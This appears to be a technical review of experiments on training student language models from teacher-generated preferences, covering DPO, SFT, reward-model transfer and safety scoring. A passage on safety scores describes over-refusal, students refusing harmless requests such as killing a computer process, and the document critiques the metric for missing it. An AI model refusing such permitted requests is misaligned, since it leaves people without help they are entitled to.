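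The untuned Llama won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking and 54.59% on engineering. Source-only DPO on engineering answers left its cooking score almost unchanged at 61.45%, so there was little visible harm from the domain shift for the teacher's answers to correct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that people value clear and direct answers on both forums, whereas a good news summary has a structure that a student model can't learn from Reddit posts.

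The teacher still improved Llama's answers. After SFT, Llama's win rate was 76.04% when trained on the teacher's answers and 64.94% when trained on forum replies. Because the engineering and cooking forums are similar, most of this gain probably comes from the teacher's writing rather than from exposure to cooking questions. Testing this directly would require a student trained on the teacher's answers to engineering questions, and no score has been published for one.

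The student can have a win rate above 75% without answering most questions well. When asked about the vegetables under a roasting turkey, Llama, after DPO in the teacher setting, wrote that celery, carrots and onions flavor the turkey and keep it moist. None of the published answers, from this or any other version of Llama, mentioned the string beans that the user had asked about. The answers also contradicted each other, since the untuned model wrote that the vegetables flavor the gravy and not the turkey. Even a partial answer can easily beat the reference, which was the remark about roasting potatoes in the fat.

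The same example shows a difference in style that the win rate may miss. After source-only DPO, Llama explained the vegetables in terms of smoke, grease fires and keeping the meat from sticking and burning, much as an engineer might. The researchers found that judges often rated such answers helpful even though they didn't suit a cooking forum. Moving from engineering to cooking may therefore look easier than it is, partly because the judge doesn't penalize the wrong tone.

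### Safety scores near the ceiling

For requests involving violence, the researchers replaced the win rate with a safety score, which is the percentage of a student's answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier didn't flag as harmful. Most methods scored above 95%, although OLMo's safety dropped.

With so many scores close to 100%, it is hard to tell from this test whether one method is better than another. The score also has no equivalent of the 50% yardstick, because it doesn't compare the student's answer with anything. People wrote the references for news and cooking, while those in PKU-SafeRLHF came from models in the Llama family.

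The score also can't detect over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A student that refused every prompt, or gave harmless but off-topic answers, would score 100%. The teacher's instructions required more than an unflagged answer, including useful information and safe alternatives, but the safety score doesn't measure whether the student learned to provide them. For example, if a user asks how to hurt a coworker, a bare refusal and a thoughtful reply about handling conflict get the same score.

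None of the judge prompts that Karouzos and colleagues publish covers over-refusal either. A test for it would need harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about how to kill a computer process or butcher a chicken. A student trained on thousands of refusals might well refuse some of these, and its safety score would not change. The results therefore show that most students rarely produced text that the classifier flagged, but not that they responded well to people asking about violence.

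### What the experiments leave untested

All the data is in English, and each domain shift is tested in only one direction. The direction could matter a lot. Moving from news to Reddit would test whether a student model can write in a looser style and follow a rambling personal story. The four scores above also suggest that what a student learns from news transfers to Reddit more easily than the reverse.

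The students have 7 and 8 billion parameters and began without any instruction training. A developer today would more likely start from a model that already follows instructions and can write a reasonable news summary, and such a model would have less to gain. The results are consistent with this. Llama on news had the lowest starting score, 15.96%, and improved the most, while both students started near 60% on cooking and improved much less. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to expect a stronger student to improve by 67 points.

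The experiments also used only one teacher, a Llama model, which is from the same family as one of the two students. Llama gained more from the teacher's answers than OLMo did in both domains, relative to the best alternative. A larger model from the student's own family may be easier to imitate because its training data and behavior are similar. Llama may also learn better than OLMo under these settings, regardless of the teacher. Training both students on answers from a large OLMo model would help to separate these explanations.

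## What do other studies show about when preferences transfer?

The simplest alternative to building new preference pairs is to train a model on source-domain preferences and use it in the target domain, in the hope that people there want much the same thing. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy reward models lose when used this way. They did not test models that write answers.

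### Using source preferences unchanged

The researchers used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a reward model on only one dataset, then tested it on the others of the same kind. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer marked as chosen, so guessing would get 50%. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on helpfulness after training on each dataset's original labels.

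| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76% | 72.64% | 71.47% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26% | 64.67% | 77.31% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 is 11.66 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. The average drop in accuracy across all six datasets and two families of models is 5.22 points. Calculated from the published scores, the average drop is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

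The study mainly tested whether a large model can learn from a smaller model's labels, though the teacher is usually the larger model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama learned from half of a dataset's labels and then relabeled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the new labels. On HelpSteer3, the large model reached 75.74% accuracy, above the small one's 74.03%. On Anthropic Helpful, it reached only 54.42%. Always picking the longer answer would probably have worked better there, since the chosen answer is the longer one in 59% of that dataset's pairs.

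Le and colleagues split the loss from training on a source dataset $S$ and testing on a target dataset $T$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A(T \to T) - A(S \to T)}_{\text{change of dataset}} \; + \; \underbrace{A(S \to T) - A_{\text{small}}(S \to T)}_{\text{small model's labels}}$$

$A(S \to T)$ is the large model's accuracy on $T$ after training on the original labels of $S$, and $A_{\text{small}}$ is its accuracy after training on the small model's labels. On average, the first part was 5.22 points and the second was 1.15, so over 80% of the loss would remain even if the source labels were as good as the originals. Spending more on labeling Reddit summaries can therefore reduce only the smaller part.

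The losses also affect which answers a reward model selects. In one test, the large models trained on the small model's labels picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked correctly 53.55% of the time, compared with 45.17% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.18% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful.

### A proposed cause and a partial remedy

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Le and colleagues suggest that preference training pulls these representations toward features that are useful only in the source dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the training loss:

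$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \, D$$

$D$ is the average squared difference between the model's final-layer representations of the two answers and those of a frozen copy from before training. The penalty resembles the one in RLHF, but it limits changes to the model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities.

When the large Llama was trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.42% to 61.15%. In the same test with Qwen models, ANCHOR lowered accuracy from 59.39% to 56.82%. Averaged over all the tests, it cut the total loss from 6.37 points to 5.45, slightly more than the 5.22 points lost from the change of dataset. ANCHOR therefore made up for most of the harm from the small model's labels, but the student still lacked information that only target data could supply.

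The evidence for the proposed cause is suggestive. A simple classifier using the ANCHOR model's representations predicted preferences in Anthropic Helpful with 59.95% accuracy, compared with 55.06% using the ordinary model's. But a stronger penalty, which keeps the representations closer to their original state, gave worse results. The datasets also differ in prompts, answer styles and labeling rules, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

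### General preferences in medicine and law

The closest comparison to a developer's actual choice is in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with DPO, some on 35,000 general human preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and others on AI preferences built for medicine or Chinese law.

The CAPS method starts from a written criterion, such as a provision of China's Civil Code. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes questions to which the criterion should apply, and a pool of models writes 20 answers to each question. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores every answer from 1 to 10 twice, once with the criterion in its prompt and once without. CAPS keeps a question only if the answers that meet the criterion also score moderately higher than the other answers when the criterion is left out of the prompt.

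For each possible pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the difference between the two answers' scores with the criterion and $\Delta_B$ the difference without it. CAPS keeps a pair only if

$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)} \geq 0.6$$

This removes pairs in which the chosen answer is better mainly for other reasons, such as style. In one medical example, a woman with high triglycerides asks for a drug that won't harm her muscles. One answer recommends omega-3 fatty acids, and a second, fluent answer recommends fenofibrate, which can cause muscle damage. The judge scores them 8 and 6 without the criterion but 9 and 1 with it, so the ratio is 1 and the pair stays in.

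The final datasets had about 2,000 medical pairs and 6,158 legal ones. The tests were HealthBench for medicine, PLawBench for practical legal work and MSLR for multistep legal reasoning.

| Test and student | Before training | General human pairs | Domain-specific AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 8B | 41.53 | 45.19 | 45.30 |
| HealthBench, 14B | 45.34 | 47.59 | 47.91 |
| PLawBench, 8B | 41.29 | 44.94 | 47.89 |
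| PLawBench, 14B | 46.31 | 49.44 | 51.25 |
| MSLR, 8B | 55.58 | 45.03 | 61.62 |
| MSLR, 14B | 60.37 | 47.66 | 65.77 |

In medicine, the general preferences worked about as well as the specific ones. CAPS used almost 900,000 answers and 5.4 million judgments, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900. It gained a fraction of a point over existing data, using far fewer pairs.

The general preferences had opposite effects on two legal benchmarks, raising scores on PLawBench by more than 3 points but lowering them on MSLR by more than 10. General raters may reward clear and complete explanations, which are useful in practical legal work but don't make each step of an argument correct.

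These results come from one training run per setting, and no lawyers or doctors judged the students' answers. The two kinds of training data also differ in their questions, answers, labels and size, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the gains in law.

### AI preferences for tutoring

Scarlatos and colleagues trained their math tutor, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it further with DPO on the scored pairs. They tested it on 3,101 tutor turns from conversations outside the training set. The table reports the same two scores they used to select the training pairs (the pupil's predicted success and GPT-4o's rating), which favors the trained tutor.

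| Tutor | Chance of a correct answer | Teaching quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama before training | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama, SFT on human replies | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o's replies | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o's replies, then DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

As a check, two university students rated replies at 50 points in the conversations without knowing who had written them. They gave the DPO tutor 8.55 out of 10, GPT-4o 8.07 and the human tutors 7.36. These differences were statistically significant, but the raters barely agreed with each other (correlation of 0.15), and no real pupils took part.

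*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary et al., 2024), an earlier tutoring study, used a rule closer to labeling by source. GPT-4 and a smaller tutor model each replied to a simulated biology student and labeled their own teaching decisions, such as whether to give a hint or the solution. When the labels differed, GPT-4's reply became the chosen answer. DPO raised Llama's average agreement with GPT-4's labels from 64% to 77%, which shows that Llama became more like GPT-4 but doesn't establish that it taught better.

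In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) labeled answers as chosen or rejected purely by which model wrote them. They trained student models to help English speakers learn ten African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers from dictionary entries that native speakers had checked, and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected ones. After SFT on about 38,000 dialogues and DPO on about 31,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B's average score from a GPT-5.2 judge rose from 58.5% to 69.9%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 59.9% to 65.9%. Native speakers checked samples of the data, but the trained students' scores come from the judge.

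Whether adding DPO after SFT helped depended on which model wrote the rejected answers. After SFT alone, Llama scored 28.5 on ChrF++, a measure of overlap with reference answers. Adding DPO raised the score to 30.0 when Gemma-2-2B had written the rejected answers, but lowered it to 25.5 when Llama had written them. Belay and colleagues conclude that SFT has to come before DPO in languages with little data, because DPO alone reached only 25.9. However, DPO alone reached 29.6, higher than SFT alone, when it used the same pairs with different training settings.

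Neither the math tutoring nor the language tutoring experiments included a baseline student model trained on general preferences. The gains show that preferences built for a domain can help in that domain, but general preferences might have produced some of the same improvement.

### Which conditions govern transfer?

All the domain-specific datasets used prompts from the target domain or ones written to resemble them. The datasets differ more in how the researchers gave the teacher or judge a standard. The table includes a medical study in Persian, described below.

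| Case | Source of the standard | Compared with source preferences? | Did people judge the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | A general instruction | Yes | No |
| Medicine | Written medical criteria | Yes | No |
| Chinese law | Statutes | Yes | No |
| Math tutoring | A rubric and a model of pupils | No | Two volunteers |
| African languages | Dictionary entries | No | No |
| Persian medicine | Correct exam answers | No | No |

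**Target prompts.** Only Karouzos and colleagues changed the prompts while keeping the same teacher. They compared the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts with its summaries of news articles. The news articles worked much better, which is the best evidence that target prompts matter, although the comparison covers only one student and one pair of domains.

Training a model on text about the right subject can still prepare it for the wrong task. When Wang and colleagues used SFT to train the 8B student on about 10,000 Chinese legal conversations from an existing dataset, its score on MSLR fell from 55.58 to 31.43. In the language-tutoring study, a Llama model that other researchers had trained further on African languages scored about 33%, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary Llama. Belay and colleagues suggest that its training didn't suit a task in which the tutor explains words to English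 speakers.

The teacher's competence in the new domain also seems to matter. In machine translation, the same teacher can beat the reference translations in one direction and lose to them in the other. None of the studies here trained the same student on pairs from a competent teacher and an incompetent one in the same domain, so the importance of competence is an inference, supported by how often researchers gave the teacher extra help.

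In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek reasoning model the correct answers to Persian medical exam questions and had it write explanations. They used these explanations as the chosen answers and the student model's own wrong attempts as the rejected ones. In a smaller share of the roughly 11,000 pairs, the chosen answer was the student's own corrected attempt. The student scored 52.98% on a translated medical exam after training, compared with 46.64% before. But the trained student's score came from a majority vote over five attempts at each question, while the untrained model answered once. When both answered directly, without reasoning step by step, the trained student did no better, so the preference pairs may account for little of the gain.

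*PrivMedChat* (2026) avoids relying on a model's medical knowledge by reversing the labels. The physician's reply is always the chosen answer, and the rejected one comes from a small Llama model told to act as a non-expert. This makes the labels safer, but beating a deliberately weak answer is weak evidence that the physician would beat a strong teacher.

Wang and colleagues came close to testing directly whether a judge selects better training pairs when its prompt includes the standard. They selected all pairs from the same pool of legal answers. The 8B student scored 42.49 on PLawBench when the pairs came from a judge that couldn't see the statutes, 44.10 when they came from one that could, and 47.89 when both judges were used. The statutes seem to have helped, but the 1.6-point difference between the first two scores comes from single runs and could be chance. On a general test of following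 instructions, the student trained with the judge that couldn't see the statutes did slightly better than the one trained with the judge that could.

Training on pairs selected without any judge lowered the legal score from the untrained model's 41.29 to 33.39. Wang and colleagues say this happened because random pairing often reverses the legally correct preference. But random labels should be right about as often as they are wrong, so training on noise may by itself have caused some of the drop.

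Writing a goal into a prompt doesn't ensure that the teacher can meet it. Scarlatos and colleagues told GPT-4o to write replies that would lead the pupil to a correct answer, but its predicted success rate was only 49%. The DPO student reached 65% because the researchers had scored candidate replies for that result. Giving this score more weight relative to teaching quality generally raised the student's predicted success rate and lowered its teaching rating, so changing the scoring standard affected the student even when the prompts stayed the same.

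In some fields, writing the standard takes expert work. For *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues had clinicians refine model-drafted scoring rubrics for 7,034 medical examples, then condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles. Their work suggests that much of a clinical standard can be put into words, but the 119 principles are far longer than the one-sentence instruction that a teacher model for news received.

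**Distance from the source.** Le and colleagues tested transfer between different pairs of datasets but had no single measure of how far apart two datasets are. The largest losses, about 12 to 14 points in each direction, were between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. Of the helpfulness datasets, these two also differ most in length, with chosen answers averaging 389 and 56 tokens respectively. Length may explain part of the loss, but the two datasets also had different annotators and rating methods.

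The direction of transfer can matter as much as the distance. Reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF were about 10 points less accurate on RAIL than models trained on RAIL, but models trained on RAIL were about 7 points more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. A developer with preferences from a similar domain would need to test them on the target domain before concluding that new preference pairs are necessary.

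## Does the student learn a preference or copy the teacher?

A student whose summaries beat the news highlights 83% of the time may only have copied a teacher that writes well. It may also have learned what makes one summary better than another, in which case it could keep improving after learning to write like its teacher. If copying is enough, a developer can use SFT on the teacher's answers without building preference pairs.

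SFT helps separate learning a preference from copying the teacher because it uses only the chosen answers. If DPO improves a student that has already been through SFT on the same answers, the improvement probably comes from the contrast with the rejected ones.

### What the rejected answers add

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments on news and cooking, the rejected answers added almost nothing. The table uses the published win rates to show how many points each method gained or lost in the target domain, compared with stopping after SFT on the teacher's answers.

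| Method added after SFT | Llama, news | OLMo, news | Llama, cooking | OLMo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.87 | +1.72 | −0.52 | −1.47 |
| KTO | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| ORPO | −0.99 | +0.91 | +0.11 | −0.92 |
| PPO | −21.95 | −9.62 | −3.59 | +1.76 |
| GRPO | −3.18 | −1.65 | −13.65 | −1.64 |

Only four of the 20 changes are gains, and the largest gain is 1.76 points. Each change comes from a single training run, so many are small enough to be noise. For example, when Llama trained on a tenth of the news data, KTO finished 0.7 points above SFT instead of 0.36 below. KTO's changes may also be small because its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was less than a tenth of DPO's.

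Llama still had plenty of room to improve on news. Before DPO, it beat the highlights 83.37% of the time, while the teacher beat them 96.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Llama should therefore win only about 15% of direct comparisons with the teacher. After DPO, that estimate falls to about 12%.

Pairs of the same kind did help when the teacher summarized Reddit posts, with the posters' own summaries as the rejected answers. After SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries, Llama won 72.41% of comparisons on Reddit and 44.15% on news. DPO on the pairs then raised these win rates to 90.52% and 62.88%, a gain of more than 18 points in each domain. With the same teacher and labeling rule, DPO on news pairs lowered the win rate by almost five points. The size of the news dataset probably doesn't explain the difference, because DPO also did worse than SFT with a tenth of the news pairs.

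### When imitation is enough

Researchers had already seen SFT match a full RLAIF pipeline in general-purpose chatbots. In 2023, developers often ran SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers and trained on its choices. The second stage improved the chatbots, but the improvement may not have come from the preferences, because this was also the first stage in which GPT-4 influenced the student. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers instead.

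They used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and base models from several families, including Llama and Mistral. For RLAIF, they ran SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired GPT-3.5's answer with one from the student, had GPT-4 pick the better one, and ran DPO on these preferences. They trained the competing students with SFT alone, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

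RLAIF clearly beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, by more than 10 points of win rate in some cases. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers for the SFT stage and judged the pairs, DPO added little or nothing. The researchers found similar results when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude. They conclude that AI feedback helps when the judge is stronger than the model that wrote the SFT answers.

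This is surprising because the model that judged the training pairs also graded the finished students, using the same prompt, which should have given students trained with RLAIF an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem. A student can take any of 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The teacher's actions tend to rank around the 80th percentile by reward, and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions, and another learns from 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of the student's own actions. The copy that imitates the teacher earns a higher average reward. The other copy improves, but its pairs contain hardly any excellent actions, so it can't learn which actions are excellent.

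In the toy problem, the teacher only judges answers and doesn't write any. In the chatbot experiments and the method for new domains, the pairs include the teacher's answers, so the student sees good examples. However, the student sees the same examples more directly in SFT.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference training works so well with human preferences because people who have to write answers in bulk often write mediocre ones, but still recognize a good answer when they see it. Their choices therefore contain information that their writing lacks. A large model can write a detailed answer as easily as a brief one, so its choices may add little to what its answers already show.

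The effect of preference data also depends on the student. Llama 7B had gained little from GPT-4's feedback, so the researchers swapped its preference pairs with Mistral 7B's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's pairs. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The base model mattered far more than whose answers were in the pairs, which may be one reason Llama and OLMo respond differently to the same teacher data.

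### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on pairs of weak answers can improve a student. This suggests that students can do more than copy, since only copying a weaker model's answers would make them worse.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. The researchers trained copies of it in different ways:

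| Training | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the student toward the number of headings in the examples, as copying would. DPO taught it to prefer more headings, and it went on to make almost every word a heading. It can't have copied this from the training answers, because none of them had more than three headings. This is good evidence that a student can learn a preference, but it also shows that DPO can take a preference to an extreme.

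The researchers then applied the same idea to answer quality. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Ai2's Tülu 3 that had been through SFT but not preference training. For each of Tülu 3's prompts, a small model wrote the chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer, so the pairs were labeled by source, without a judge. The table compares the results with those from Tülu 3's original preference data, for which GPT-4o rated answers from much larger models at a cost of about $10,000.

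| DPO data | Chosen writer's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

Qwen 3B is about as good as the student overall but much better at math, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark to the student's 31.2, so the student could have improved at math by copying it. Llama 3B's pairs are cleaner evidence that the student does more than copy. Llama 3B scored 62.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, below the student's 66.1, yet training on its pairs raised the student's score to 68.8.

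Labeling the larger model's answer as better worked here, even though the labels were far from perfect. When GPT-4o judged the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Training on them still gave an average of 63.4, slightly above the 62.9 from training on GPT-4o's labels.

Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers has to be. They built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Students generally improved more as the average gap grew, but gaps above about 0.55 points brought no further benefit. Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and another strong model, 32B or 14B, wrote the rejected ones.

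The researchers suspect that both answers in these pairs were so much better than the student's own that DPO taught the student to avoid good writing. That is less likely with news highlights, which the student already beats easily after SFT. It could well happen in medicine or law, if the developer uses references written by specialists as the rejected answers.

By contrast, SFT on the Qwen models' answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. Even SFT on the 72B model's answers improved the student less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones.

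### Why the difference can be better than either answer

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for a much simpler student, a classifier that sorts points into two classes with a straight boundary through the center of the data. The direction the boundary faces determines the classifier's accuracy. An 80% accurate classifier's boundary faces 36 degrees away from the correct direction, and the boundary of one that does no better than random guessing faces 90 degrees away.

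Two teachers of the same kind label every data point. Training moves the student toward the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. On average, this moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Each direction has a correct component and an error component. The better teacher's correct component is larger, so some of it remains after the subtraction, even when both teachers are less accurate than the student.

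Some error survives too, and it does the most harm when it points the same way as the student's existing error. The theorem's key condition is that the useful part must outweigh this harm:

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The symbols $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors, and the angle brackets measure how much two errors point in the same direction. The left side is the quality gap multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The right side is the overlap between the student's error and the error left after the subtraction.

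In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always nearly at right angles, so they barely overlap. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of such teachers can improve the student. Training also has to stop before the student picks up too much of the teachers' error.

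Real language models learn from similar text and probably share many mistakes, so their errors aren't random. If the models that write the chosen and rejected answers share a mistake, it cancels out in $e_c - e_r$. This may be an advantage of taking both answers from one family of models, as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 do.

When a person wrote the rejected answer, a mistake that the teacher shares with the student may not cancel out. In the example above, the benefit disappears if the student's errors have a correlation of just 0.25 with the better teacher's and the worse teacher's errors are unrelated. That figure follows from the theorem's condition, but Geng and colleagues didn't test such a case, and a language model is much more complicated than this classifier.

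### A preference without text to copy

A teacher can also pass on a preference without writing any answers. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a teacher with only 125 million parameters. They trained it with DPO on part of Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then used it to label the remaining pairs without their human labels. In each pair, they marked as chosen the answer whose probability under the teacher had risen more, or fallen less, during its DPO training.

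Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters learned about as much from the small teacher's labels as from human labels, and sometimes more, as measured by a separate reward model. When GPT-4 compared the two sets of students, each won about half the time. Larger teachers trained in the same way did no better than the small one. In one test, the small teacher's labels worked better than those of GPT-4, which had only a prompt to indicate what people wanted. The students were still trained with SFT on the chosen answers, but those answers were already in the dataset, so the students can't have imitated the small teacher's writing.

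Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, improved on this by giving more weight to the labels in which the small teacher was more confident. Each pair's weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores that the small teacher gives the chosen and rejected answers. If the scores are equal, the pair has no weight. A difference of one point gives it a weight of 0.46, and a difference of three points gives it 0.91. With human labels for only 20% of the data, students trained this way did better than students trained on human labels for all of it.

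A developer with no preference data in the target domain cannot use either approach, because the small teacher needs human labels from the same dataset. Even at the 20% setting, Afzali and colleagues used about 34,000 of them. But these results show that a model's judgments can be useful even when the model is far too weak to be worth imitating.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that compare preference training with SFT differ in several ways at once.

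| Experiment | Student before preference training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and cooking | Base model after SFT on the teacher's answers | The teacher's | The reference | Judge's win rate |
| Chatbots | Base model after SFT on 10% of the prompts | The judge's pick | The other answer | Judge's win rate |
| Delta learning | Tülu, after extensive SFT | A small model's | A smaller model's | 11 benchmarks |

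**Starting model.** The base models still had to learn the task, and models learn this quickly from good examples. Tülu had already trained on many answers, some from people and some from GPT-4o, so it had less to gain from imitating more. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made SFT look worse in their comparison.

The evaluations also measure different qualities. A judge that compares a summary with the highlights may favor thoroughness and polish, which a student can copy. Most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks check whether an answer is correct or follows instructions. But about a third of the student's average gain from the Qwen 3B pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, the only one of these benchmarks on which a model judges general quality. The student's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

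Quality may be one of the clearer differences between two answers when both come from small models in the same family. But if the pair is a teacher's summary and a set of news highlights, DPO also pushes the student toward the preferred answer's style in every way the two differ.

The heading experiment suggests why this might help on Reddit pairs and hurt on news pairs. After SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries, Llama was still well short of the teacher, so pushing it away from the posters' summaries moved it in a useful direction. After SFT on news, it already wrote much like the teacher, so pushing it away from the highlights could have carried it past the teacher's style, toward summaries that are too long or too formulaic. Comparing summary lengths before and after DPO would be one way to check.

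### How DPO can succeed on paper and fail in use

The DPO loss depends only on how much more the chosen answer has gained than the rejected one. It doesn't require the chosen answer to become more probable. The table shows two possible results of training on one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
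| Model A | +20 | −10 | 0.1 × (20 + 10) = 3 | 0.049 |
| Model B | −10 | −40 | 0.1 × (−10 + 40) = 3 | 0.049 |

If the chosen answer is 100 tokens long, Model A has made each of its tokens about 22% more probable on average, while Model B has made each about 10% less probable. Both models have the same loss and rank the same share of pairs correctly, a measure developers often watch during training. But Model B has become less likely to write either answer. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, it has become more likely to write something else, and the pair gives no evidence of whether those other answers are any good.

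The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training on the two delta learning datasets that made the student worse.

Other methods can tell the two models apart. KTO scores each answer separately. Leaving out its correction for the model's overall drift, its loss on the two answers is

$$\big[1 - \sigma(\beta \log \rho(y_w))\big] + \big[1 - \sigma(-\beta \log \rho(y_l))\big]$$

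where $\rho$ is again an answer's probability now divided by its probability before training. This comes to 0.39 for Model A and 0.75 for Model B. ORPO includes the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, which rises whenever that answer becomes less probable. A developer who prefers DPO can track the probability of the chosen answers along with the loss, and stop if it falls steadily.

### Learning the style instead of the lesson

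A low loss can also mislead when the student finds an easy way to tell the answers apart. For *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues ran DPO on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on general and safety data. The preference pairs used 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied Karouzos and colleagues' safety prompts. Wang's team varied where the answers came from, then gave each model harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge its replies. The last column averages the published results for the six models, and lower is better.

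| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who set the label | Seriously harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's best | Student's worst | Reward model | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Dataset's preferred | Dataset's other answer | People | 26% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | Reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | Source | 54% |
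| A larger open model's | Student's own | Source | 55% |
| Dataset's preferred | Student's own | Source | 57% |

Training on preference pairs that included GPT-4o's answers led the student to give almost four times as many seriously harmful replies as training on pairs made entirely from its own answers. The choice of data made almost no difference on five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the problem.

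The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, but declined slowly when they came from the student itself. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but often couldn't separate the student's best answers from its worst. They conclude that DPO on GPT-4o's answers had taught the students to recognize a writing style but very little about safety.

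The style in question is hard to identify. For one student, matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers lowered the rate of seriously harmful replies only from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the answers' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. The safest students came from pairs that were moderately hard to tell apart. Harder pairs worked less well, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

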